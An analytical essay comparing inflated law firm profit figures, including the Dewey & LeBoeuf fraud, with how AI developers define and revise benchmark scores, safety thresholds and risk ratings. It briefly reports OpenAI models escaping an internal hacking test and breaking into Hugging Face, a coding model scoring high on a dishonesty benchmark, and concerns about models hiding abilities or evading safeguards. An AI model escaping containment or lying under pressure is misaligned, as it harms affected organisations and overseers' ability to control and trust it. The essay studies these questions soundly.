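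The Global Legal Post's *Freshfields axes equity partners following pay overhaul*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Freshfields has also cut equity partners in London, Paris and Germany, and that dozens of its roughly 500 partners received smaller shares of the profit. The firm stopped publishing its PEP in 2023, when the figure was £2.09 million, so it is less likely to have added the new tier to improve a published number, although the trade press still estimates its PEP and potential hires can read the estimates. Outsiders also will not be able to calculate the tier's effect on PEP from the firm's own figures.

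### Ranking the same firms by all partners' pay

For fiscal 2020, The American Lawyer ranked firms both by PEP and by the all-partner average. Kirkland & Ellis, the largest US firm by revenue, came third on PEP with $6.194 million and twentieth on the all-partner average with $2.923 million. Davis Polk came second on both. Its figure was $6.35 million each time because the ranking counted all its partners as equity partners.

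Firms lower in the ranking moved even more. Jones Day, which also had the same figure on both measures, rose from 72nd on PEP to 50th on the all-partner average, while Lewis Brisbois fell from 77th to 99th. Gordon Rees had 54 equity partners among 871 lawyers and a PEP of just over $1 million, but its all-partner average was $321,000, the lowest of the hundred.

*A Market Analysis of the 200 Largest Law Firms* (2015), by the research firm Lawyer Metrics, seems to conflict with these examples. It found a correlation of 0.95 between PEP and the all-partner average at two-tier firms in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. A correlation of 1 would put every point exactly on a straight line. PEP ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, so a firm with a very high PEP nearly always had a high all-partner average. Some of the correlation is also automatic, since both measures include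 the equity partners' pay.

A lawyer choosing between a firm with a PEP of $1 million and one with $5 million would therefore rarely be misled by PEP alone. The correlation is much less useful for comparing two firms with similar PEPs. Because it describes differences between firms, it also offers little reassurance to someone wondering why one firm's PEP rose by 15 percent.

Nicholl (2026) reports that Kirkland had 595 equity partners and 1,228 non-equity partners in 2025, with net income of $6.62 billion and non-equity pay of $960 million. PEP was $11.1 million. Net income plus non-equity pay, divided by all 1,823 partners, gives an all-partner average of about $4.16 million. PEP was 2.1 times the all-partner average in fiscal 2020 and 2.7 times in 2025.

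Kirkland's PEP rose 20 percent in 2025. The all-partner average rose about 13 percent, calculated from the growth rates Nicholl gives. Revenue per lawyer rose nearly 11 percent, to $2.55 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Kirkland holds steady as world's highest-grossing firm*. Kirkland had a very good year by all three measures. Its equity tier grew 3.8 percent, so the rise in PEP did not come from having fewer owners. The all-partner average grew more slowly than PEP mainly because the firm added non-equity partners, who earn about $780,000 each, faster than it added owners.

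The gap between Simpson Thacher's two measures has probably widened too. In fiscal 2020 its PEP was $5.232 million and its all-partner average was $4.958 million. If its 149 non-equity partners earned an average of $1 million in 2025, which is only a guess, its all-partner average was about $5.6 million. That would be a rise of 13 percent in five years, compared with 64 percent for PEP. But the all-partner average would make the firm look worse than it was, because some of the 149 were presumably associates in 2020 and so were not counted in that year's average.

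### Citi's comparison with the published figures

All of these calculations assume that firms report their numbers correctly. In 2011 the Wall Street Journal reported that many might not. Citi Private Bank's law firm group, a leading lender to law firms, had reportedly compared the PEP that The American Lawyer published for 2010 with its own figures. According to the ABA Journal's *Are BigLaw Firms Inflating Partner Profits?*, Citi found that 22 percent of the top 50 firms had overstated PEP by more than 20 percent, 16 percent by 10 to 20 percent, and 15 percent by 5 to 10 percent. In total, slightly over half of the firms had overstated it by at least 5 percent.

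The newspaper got this from one source who knew what Citi had told law firm leaders at a briefing, and Citi did not confirm it. Above the Law reported that The American Lawyer asked Citi for the figures and Citi declined. So the magazine could not check which firms had supplied doubtful numbers, or why the numbers differed.

Robin Sparkman, The American Lawyer's editor in chief, said that most of its profit figures were identical to Citi's or within 10 percent of them. That is compatible with the leaked findings, in which a minority of firms, 38 percent, had figures more than 10 percent too high. Sparkman also thought that the magazine might define equity partners more strictly than Citi.

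A stricter definition of partner would make the magazine's PEP higher than Citi's. If Citi counted all 100 owners of the 150-partner firm and the magazine excluded the 20 with mostly fixed pay, the magazine's PEP would be 15 percent higher. If it excluded 30 such partners, the gap would be about 26 percent. Definitions alone could produce even the largest differences that Citi reportedly found, though it is unlikely that they did so at every firm.

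A firm could also overstate its PEP by applying the magazine's rule to only half of the calculation. If it left the 20 partners out of its head count but did not deduct their pay from net income, it would divide $200 million by 80 and report $2.5 million. The correct figure is $2.0 million under Citi's count and $2.3 million under the magazine's. The published PEP would not show whether the error was deliberate.

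In *The mirage of law firm profits*, the law professor Ribstein (2011) blamed firms' reliance on "an easily manipulable number" rather than deliberate lying. He pointed out that The American Lawyer had reported a rise in PEP of only 8.4 percent for 2010, less than many of the alleged errors. That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a firm that overstates PEP by the same proportion every year still reports the right growth rate. But in 2010 the magazine also changed how it counted heads, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the 8.4 percent figure.

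Sparkman said revenue per lawyer was a better measure of a firm's health than PEP, but that measure still depends on the firm reporting its revenue truthfully.

### Dewey & LeBoeuf

Dewey & LeBoeuf was a New York firm with about a thousand lawyers. According to the ABA Journal's *Riding the Revenue Roller-Coaster*, its revenue fell 11.3 percent in 2009, but its reported PEP rose 3.4 percent, to $1.6 million, after it cut the number of equity partners by 10 percent. Those figures imply that net income fell by about 7 percent. At that point Dewey looked like many other firms whose PEP had held up because they had fewer equity partners.

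On 7 March 2012 Dewey reported slightly better results for 2011. *The Am Law 100, the Early Numbers* (Triedman, 2012) gave revenue of $935 million and profits of $340.5 million, with 190 equity and 115 non-equity partners, which made profits per equity partner (PEP) about $1.8 million. Three weeks later Bloomberg published a much lower figure for the firm's 2011 earnings, $250 million, which had also come from Dewey's management.

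The American Lawyer then reviewed its own numbers. *Dewey LeBoeuf's 2010, 2011 Profits, Revenues Revised* (Triedman, 2012) reported the results on 3 April. One current and one former partner had corroborated the lower figures in Bloomberg's story, and the magazine had seen what appeared to be an audited financial statement for 2010.

| Dewey's 2011 results | First reported | Revised |
|---|---|---|
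| Revenue | $935m | $782m |
| Equity partners' profits | $340.5m | $197.5m |
| PEP | $1.8m | $1.04m |
| Revenue per lawyer | $900,000 | $750,000 |

The firm insisted that its first numbers were accurate. Janis Meyer, its general counsel, wrote that it used one method for its internal accounts and another for the magazine, and assumed that every firm in the survey did the same.

Partner classification cannot explain most of the difference. Both versions of PEP divide by 190 equity partners, so they differ only in the profits. In the revised figures, all partners shared $254 million, of which non-equity partners received $56.5 million. Even if Dewey had mistakenly counted that money as the owners' profit, it would explain only $56.5 million of the $143 million gap. Revenue was also overstated by $153 million, and moving partners between tiers does not change revenue. Sparkman's preferred measure,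 revenue per lawyer, would not have avoided the problem, since the first figure was 20 percent above the revised one.

The correction mattered for hiring. Above the Law noted that it moved Dewey from well ahead of DLA Piper, which had just hired several Dewey lawyers, to somewhat behind. At least 40 partners had already left Dewey that year, and the firm collapsed later in 2012.

In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought civil charges against five of Dewey's former executives and finance staff over a $150 million bond offering in 2010. The SEC (2014) alleged that they had inflated the firm's 2008 profitability by about $36 million, or 15 percent, and misstated its 2009 results by $23 million. One alleged method was to reclassify $13.8 million of pay as distributions to equity partners, although the recipients had no equity. According to the complaint, as quoted by Courthouse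 News, they were salaried partners and "of counsels" (senior lawyers who are not partners).

This is close to the reverse of a de-equitization. When Hogan Lovells moved owners into its second tier, their pay became an expense, which lowered net income, and the firm disclosed how many partners it had in each tier. Dewey allegedly reclassified lawyers' pay from an expense to a share of the profits, which raised net income, although the lawyers stayed on salaries. Hogan Lovells lawfully changed people's contracts, which can make PEP a poor guide to how the business is doing. If the SEC was right, Dewey made an entry in its accounts that was false under any definition.

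The SEC also cited an email with a schedule of suggested savings that included $7.5 million for "Accounting Tricks". In another email, Joel Sanders, the chief financial officer, wrote, "I don't want to cook the books anymore."

Prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case. The first jury deadlocked on many of the charges. A second jury convicted Sanders of securities fraud, a scheme to defraud and conspiracy, and acquitted Stephen DiCarmine, the former executive director, according to the ABA Journal's *Dewey's former CFO is convicted for misleading lenders*. Steven Davis, the former chairman, avoided a retrial through a deferred prosecution agreement. The judge fined Sanders $1 million and ordered 750 hours of community service, but no prison time, according to the ABA Journal's *Former Dewey CFO escapes jail time for misleading lenders before firm's collapse*. In the civil case, a court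 entered judgments against DiCarmine and Sanders in April 2018 (SEC, 2018). That September, it entered judgments against Davis and the two other defendants, with their consent (later SEC notice, 2018).

Those cases were about what Dewey had told its lenders and bond buyers. The American Lawyer has no power to audit or penalize a firm, and it dealt with the figures Dewey had given it by correcting the ranking.

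## Finding the parts of an AI developer's figure that can be redefined

The American Lawyer could correct Dewey's PEP once it had better numbers, because PEP has only two inputs. The figures AI developers publish usually depend on more choices, and outsiders often cannot find out what the developer chose.

### What developers report and who reads it

Developers publish many of their test results in a system card (or model card), the report that accompanies a new model. It normally includes benchmark scores, such as the share of a set of programming tasks the model completed, and failure rates from safety tests, such as how often the model answered a request it should have refused. Developers with a safety framework usually add a rating of how dangerous the model's abilities are. Twelve developers had published such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI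 Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Developers also publish counts of incidents in which a model did something harmful or unauthorized, and estimates of how much of their own work AI now does.

Customers use benchmark scores to choose a model. Anthropic's system cards put its Fable 5 model at 80.0 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and the earlier Opus 4.8 at 69.2 percent, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). Regulators and safety researchers pay more attention to the ratings and failure rates. Investors want to know how much AI research the models can do themselves. Most of these readers have to rely on the developer at first. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that developers report most benchmark scores for leading models, and that independent checks arrive weeks to months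 after release.

### The parts that a definition controls

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) advises metric designers to imagine beforehand how people could game their metrics. A reader can do the same with a published figure by asking which parts of it would change if the developer revised a definition but not the model.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) expresses a benchmark score as h(θ; p, r, j) + ε, where θ is the model's underlying ability, p is how the testers prompt the model, r is the computing budget, j is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε is random error. The function h depends on the benchmark and its version. A score can therefore change while the model's ability stays the same. The table below covers similar choices and others that affect failure rates, incident counts and risk ratings. All the examples are invented.

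| Part of the figure | Example of a change | Effect on what the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions covered | The main model fails 2% of safety tests, and a smaller version with the same name fails 8%. The developer reports the main model alone instead of the average of the two. | Failure rate falls from 5% to 2% |
| Tasks or events counted | The model solves 300 of 500 tasks. The developer drops 50 tasks as faulty, including 10 that the model had solved. | Score rises from 60% to 64% |
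| Attempts allowed | The model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. The developer allows five attempts instead of one. | Score rises from 30% to 83% |
| What scores as success or failure | Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 40 fully and 60 partly. The developer stops counting partial answers as failures. | Failure rate falls from 10% to 4% |
| What the total is divided by | The developer divides 40 harmful answers by all 100,000 requests, not by the 1,000 harmful ones. | Failure rate falls from 4% to 0.04% |
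| Where the threshold lies | The model scores 55% on a test of dangerous ability. The developer raises the score that requires more safeguards from 50% to 60%. | Score stays at 55%, but the model is now below the threshold |

Any of these changes could be reasonable. Results from a faulty task aren't very informative, and a company deciding whether to install a chatbot may want to know how often harmful answers occur in ordinary use. The effects also multiply. A developer that stopped counting partial answers and divided by all requests would cut its failure rate from 10 percent to 0.04 percent, a factor of 250.

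Incident counts depend almost entirely on which events qualify. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. A California official said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Amendments had also narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A count of incidents reportable under SB 53 would have omitted this one, although OpenAI disclosed it publicly.

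### How often developers leave the definitions out

In *Evaluation Cards*, the largest survey of this question, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that almost no published result includes enough detail to reproduce it. They collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and looked for a few basic settings, such as the maximum length of the model's answers and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Results from tests in which the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, never included the limits on the run.

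Developers disclosed fewer of their settings than outsiders did. In 180 cases where both had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders gave 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average and developers gave 0.0 percent. The zero is a little suspicious, because the database draws on leaderboards, testing software and contributions from volunteers, and may lack a setting that a developer mentioned only in the text of a system card. But a setting that readers have to search a long document to find is not much more useful to them than a missing one.

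Two sources can rarely be compared, because only one party reported a score for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5 percent limit in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because the limit does not account for small samples.

Even a model's name can be too vague to show which version was tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 research records and found that only seven identified the exact version. The others used product or family names, which a developer can keep while changing the system. The records were research publications rather than developers' reports, so the problem extends beyond self-reporting.

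Individual system cards look somewhat better on closer reading. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies it to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. None of the cards gave a sample question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

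These were among the most detailed cards available in spring 2025, so other developers' reports were probably less complete. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was improving. Some gaps are reasonable, because publishing a sample question about weapons could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer could black out the sensitive parts, or show an independent reviewer what it cannot publish.

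The virology results in the o3 card show how much a scoring rule can matter. OpenAI used a test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. Anyone who read only the card would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. There is no sign of concealment, since OpenAI had stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

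Developers report even less about social effects such as bias and energy use. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored reports for detail from 0 to 3. Developers' reports at release averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Much of that gap may come from how the researchers chose sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic, so those studies covered their topic, whereas a release report scored zero on any topic it skipped. Developers' own reporting also declined over time, which the choice of sources explains less easily. One person at a developer told the researchers that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

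### Where the comparison with law firms holds

The arithmetic of reclassification also applies when a developer splits a failure rate by category. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 safety tests. It classes 800 as ordinary requests, and the model fails 24 of them (3 percent). It classes the other 200 as adversarial requests, meaning deliberate attempts to trick the model, and the model fails 80 of them (40 percent). The developer then reclassifies 50 of the ordinary requests as adversarial. The model had failed 10 of those 50 (20 percent).

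The ordinary failure rate falls to 14 out of 750, about 1.9 percent, and the adversarial rate falls to 90 out of 250, or 36 percent. Both rates improve for the same reason that both tiers' averages rose at the 150-partner firm, but the model still fails 104 of the 1,000 tests.

Risk ratings fit the comparison less well, because a rating is a judgement about one model and creates duties for the developer. Under OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development too. Eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting development. The American Lawyer's 50 percent rule is also a threshold, but a partner who crosses it affects only the firm's published figures. If a developer moves a capability threshold,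 people may use a model with weaker protections.

A rating also has no equivalent of the all-partner average, because a single model's rating is not part of a larger total. The reader has to compare the wording of the old and new thresholds, which is often loose. In its review of 2025 frameworks, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI developers, found that the thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mainly described what a model could help someone do. xAI used numbers, and for biological and chemical risks it required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This failure rate depends on which questions xAI counts as restricted and what it counts as an answer.

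### Who writes the definition and what a change costs

A magazine decides which partners count towards PEP, whereas AI developers write their own capability thresholds and can revise them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use but doesn't set any.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu then checked whether developers had disclosed these changes and any newly added commitments, excluding xAI, which had published no explanations. For 64 percent of these 392 changes and additions, a reader of the developer's explanation could not have identified what had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, the explanation did not mention even the general type of commitment. Developers were more likely to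 leave out a weakening (70 percent) than a strengthening (52 percent).

Zhu does not infer an intent to hide anything, since the people who write these explanations may just be keener to describe what they have added. Language models did much of the coding of changes and all the checks on it, with Zhu making the final decisions, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Anthropic does better than the others in one respect, because it has published marked-up versions showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

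Redefining a test is also much easier than reclassifying a partner. Hogan Lovells had to persuade its partners to move into the non-equity tier, and a partner who objects to such a move can leave and take clients along. Reclassified partners also know what happened and can tell reporters. A developer can move a test question from one category to another without anyone's consent, and perhaps only a few employees will ever know.

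However, someone who still has the old test and the old model can run them again to see what figure the earlier definition would have given. This only works if the developer has said how it ran the test, so the missing settings matter.

Developers often have good scientific reasons to change a test. Models reach the top of the scale, questions turn out to be wrong, and answers leak into training data. Safety tests have to become harder as models improve, or they stop distinguishing dangerous models from those that are only capable. Even a justified change means that new results can't be compared with earlier ones, as happened when new scans changed lung cancer staging.

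METR's own time-horizon test is an example. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Costa compared the results of seven models that METR had measured on both the original test and a revised version. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.206, so two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 2 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. With so few models the estimate is rough, and the true factor could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. A trend line that joined the old results to the new ones could show faster progress than either version would alone.

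### High ability for customers, low ability for safety reviewers

A law firm wants its PEP to look high to everyone, so outsiders needed a second source to catch an overstated figure. An AI developer wants its models to look capable to customers and investors, but a finding of dangerous capability can delay a release and require expensive security. An outsider can therefore compare the developer's published capability claims with its published findings on dangerous capability.

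AI developers are under considerable pressure to look capable. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, admitted that current revenue cannot justify the industry's spending, which he described as a bet on AI that improves itself. Yet several safety frameworks treat the ability to automate AI research as a danger that requires more safeguards.

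A developer could announce that its new model solves 83 percent of a set of computer security tasks, while its system card reports 30 percent on the same tasks, below a threshold of 50 percent. Both figures could be correct if the first is based on five attempts at each task and the second on one. If the model has an independent 30 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task, all five attempts fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so it solves about 83 percent of the tasks. But if it always solves the same 30 percent of tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. A reader therefore needs results for each task to work out the five-attempt figure from the single-attempt score.

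The higher figure is better to compare with the threshold, because an attacker can usually try more than once. In seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, the developer also states that it intends to test models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities. So if the two figures differ for legitimate reasons, the safety figure should usually be the higher one. When it is lower, the developer should explain why. There may be a good reason. For instance, the tasks may differ, and a model that writes excellent business software isn't necessarily good at finding new ways into a secure network.

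Real claims are rarely this easy to compare. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build its successors. DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI progress beyond historical rates. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but Zhu found that DeepMind had dropped the number. AI could be a major factor in the lab's progress without reaching the threshold, for example if research is getting harder and AI is mostly keeping the pace steady. Without the number, an outsider cannot tell how far Kavukcuoglu's claim is from the threshold.

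The incentive to understate ability also varies. It should be strongest when a model is close to a threshold that the developer has not yet crossed. Once the safeguards for that threshold are in place, admitting to slightly more ability does the developer little harm until the next one. A developer may even benefit from describing its model as dangerous, since that also makes the model sound powerful.

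*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in reports about the models they use internally, because their published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim later proves false. This is a fair point where the framework gives a number or names a test. But if the threshold is a general description and the developer has not said what result would have changed its rating, a regulator would struggle to show that the rating was wrong.

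## Checking safety ratings: thresholds, covered models and required safeguards

To rate a model under its safety framework, a developer must decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, whether the rule covers that model, and what safeguards the rating requires. All three decisions depend on the framework's wording. In six cases between April 2025 and February 2026, critics accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI or Google of weakening that wording or reading it too generously, usually close to a release. The best counterevidence is that in August and September 2026, OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest rating in its framework and slowed the model's development.

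Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four of the six cases and includes the companies' replies. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to developers' safety policies, and argues that rules developers write for themselves will drift towards the weakest ones. The account is a critic's, but its dates and scores are specific enough to check.

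### Rules that changed just before a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches increasingly dangerous abilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) includes a security standard for preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic has to meet the standard as soon as it cannot rule out that a model needs it.

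On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed this standard. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights", a group Anthropic called sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

Opus 4 therefore got a stricter label just after Anthropic had reduced what the label required. The size of the reduction depends on how many employees have access to those systems, which Anthropic did not publish. At a company with 1,000 employees, the old standard would cover all of them. The new one would cover 950 if 50 employees had that access and 400 if 600 had it, under the same ASL-3 label.

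Anthropic considered the change minor. It argued that theft adds little to the main danger at this level, which is that the model might help amateurs make biological or similar weapons. Critics replied that someone could steal the model for other reasons and let it spread. They also pointed out that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own staff may not be secure against outsiders.

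Some critics suspected that Anthropic had breached the old standard, since a company that already met it would have had less reason to lower it. But Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as having met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep up. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

A late change can be justified, because a developer learns most about a risk shortly before it has to act on it and may reasonably conclude that its old rule was stricter than necessary. But a change made eight days before a release gives outsiders almost no time to object, and Anthropic did not explain the timing, though it published a marked-up copy of the policy so anyone could see which words had changed.

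OpenAI revised its rules even closer to a release. On 15 April 2025 it made the first changes to its Preparedness Framework, which it had introduced in December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The next day it released o3, a new reasoning model.

The 2023 version rated each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The 2025 version dropped the two lower levels, so OpenAI now decides only whether a model has reached high or critical. A model that went from low to medium under the old rules would show no change under the new ones.

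OpenAI also changed which dangers it rates. It now sets thresholds for three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put several other dangers, such as a model hiding its abilities or evading safeguards, into research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI also dropped the thresholds for persuasion that were in the 2023 version, so readers could no longer look up a rating to see whether o3 was more dangerously persuasive than its predecessors.

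OpenAI held that persuasion needs other remedies, including responses from society at large. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the new version, accepts this for everyday persuasion but not for the extreme abilities that the old Critical level described. It argues that a developer should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. This seems right about tracking, since OpenAI could have kept a persuasion rating without promising to solve the problem alone.

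Another new clause drew more attention. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two OpenAI models with the same rating could therefore need different safeguards if a competitor released such a system between them. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. If it makes those announcements, readers will at least know when the requirements have changed.

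The revision also added some requirements. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised Safeguards Reports, which describe how its protections work and how it has tested them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports before a release. The announcement also calls the framework "a living document", so ratings from different years may not mean the same thing.

### Models that a limit does or does not cover

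A developer can avoid a threshold without changing it by deciding that it does not apply to a particular model. This is easy to see with xAI's August 2025 framework because its limit was unusually precise. The company would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50 percent on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies when a prompt pressures it to.

One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the limit is meant to guard against loss of control over AI, and that this risk is if anything greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models often do.

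xAI's argument has some merit, because a programmer who wants a function fixed rarely puts the model in the kind of situation that MASK tests. But if coding models were a sensible exception, xAI could have written that into the framework a week earlier. When a developer discloses an exemption only after a model has failed the test, readers can't tell whether it would have made the same exemption for a model that passed.

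xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it makes sense as a comparison with the limit only if it is a dishonesty rate. The two are not always mirror images. Suppose a model gives 49 lies, 11 evasive answers and 40 honest answers to 100 questions. Its dishonesty rate is 49 percent and its honesty rate is 40 percent. If the developer leaves the evasive answers out of the total, the dishonesty rate rises to 55 percent, which is over the limit.

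Chance also matters when a score is this close to a threshold. On a test with 1,000 questions, random variation can move the result by about three percentage points in either direction, so a model that scores 49 percent may really be at 51.

A limit is supposed to make a developer improve a model that would otherwise fail, and a developer that stops as soon as the model passes will end up just inside it. xAI may have reached 49 percent against a limit of 50 this way, although the score looks suspicious in the same way as a law firm partner who gets 49 percent of their pay from profits. The score alone can't show whether xAI instead trained the model on questions very like those in MASK, which would be more worrying because the score would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

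In Google's case, the issue was which model people were using. Its Frontier Safety Framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 meant for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

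The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this to suggest that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that for seven days the public had access to it while the published evaluations covered only its predecessor.

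The timing is suggestive but not proof, because Google may have had both an improved mode and a new model ready in the same month. The jump from 31.1 to 84.6 percent is also somewhat misleading, because Deep Think uses more computing time on each answer than the ordinary model does. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer.

Even on Google's account, the old evaluations may not have been enough. The rule as quoted applies to updates as well as new models, so it could cover a new mode of an old model. But the rule is hard to apply because the framework passage gives no benchmark or size for a "material" increase, and a big improvement on abstract puzzles does not show that a model has become better at, say, designing weapons. Google could have argued that the increase was not material to any danger. Instead it argued that the underlying model was the same, which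 an outsider could have checked only if Google had published the exact version.

### Safeguards that a rating requires

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time rated a model High for cybersecurity. The dispute was over what a High rating required OpenAI to do, not over the threshold or whether the framework covered the model.

Gallagher reads the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment, protections in case the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. In the introduction to the safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction would have thought OpenAI had done everything a High rating requires.

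OpenAI said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it calls long-range autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

An earlier commentary gives OpenAI some support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical guide to the 2025 version, said months before GPT-5.3-Codex came out that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" required misalignment safeguards when OpenAI used a model internally on a large scale. So at least one careful reader with no reason to favour OpenAI was unsure what the passage required before any release depended on it.

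A bigger problem with OpenAI's reading is that it makes the duty depend on a result nobody can reliably obtain, since the company says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. The duty might therefore never begin, even for a model that has the ability.

OpenAI also had time to clarify the wording. In December 2025, about two months before the release, it was already planning on the assumption that new models could reach High, according to a short Bloomberg report, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025). Clarifying the rule then would have let people debate it before they knew which model it would affect.

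Anthropic went further and removed a duty altogether. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Gallagher does not connect this to any particular release, so there is no interval to measure. (Anthropic had by then written a separate document to comply with California's AI law.)

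Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the decision by writing that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it might have had to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls because of this pressure.

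His account is valuable because few people have seen such decisions from the inside. He also uses the pressure as an argument for dropping the commitment, so the account is not quite an admission against interest. It is evidence that people had a reason to lean towards a low rating, but not that they gave one.

His two statements are compatible, because a rating can be generous without being unreasonable. Suppose a developer's staff think there is a 10 percent chance that a model could seriously help someone make a weapon. The model fails if "ruling out" that ability means a chance below 5 percent, but passes if it means a chance below 20 percent. People could defend either standard in good faith, and those who know that the stricter one would stop the company's work may come to find the looser one more convincing.

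Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, pointed more to competition, telling TIME that the company could not make commitments by itself while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had expected something like this, arguing in July 2024 that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for large training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that got in the way of returns.

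If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, dropping the pause requirement could lead Anthropic to rate its models more honestly, because finding a dangerous ability now has milder consequences for the company. But readers can also infer less from a high rating. It used to mean that Anthropic had to have safeguards ready or stop, whereas under version 3.0 readers have to find out separately what the company did.

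### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

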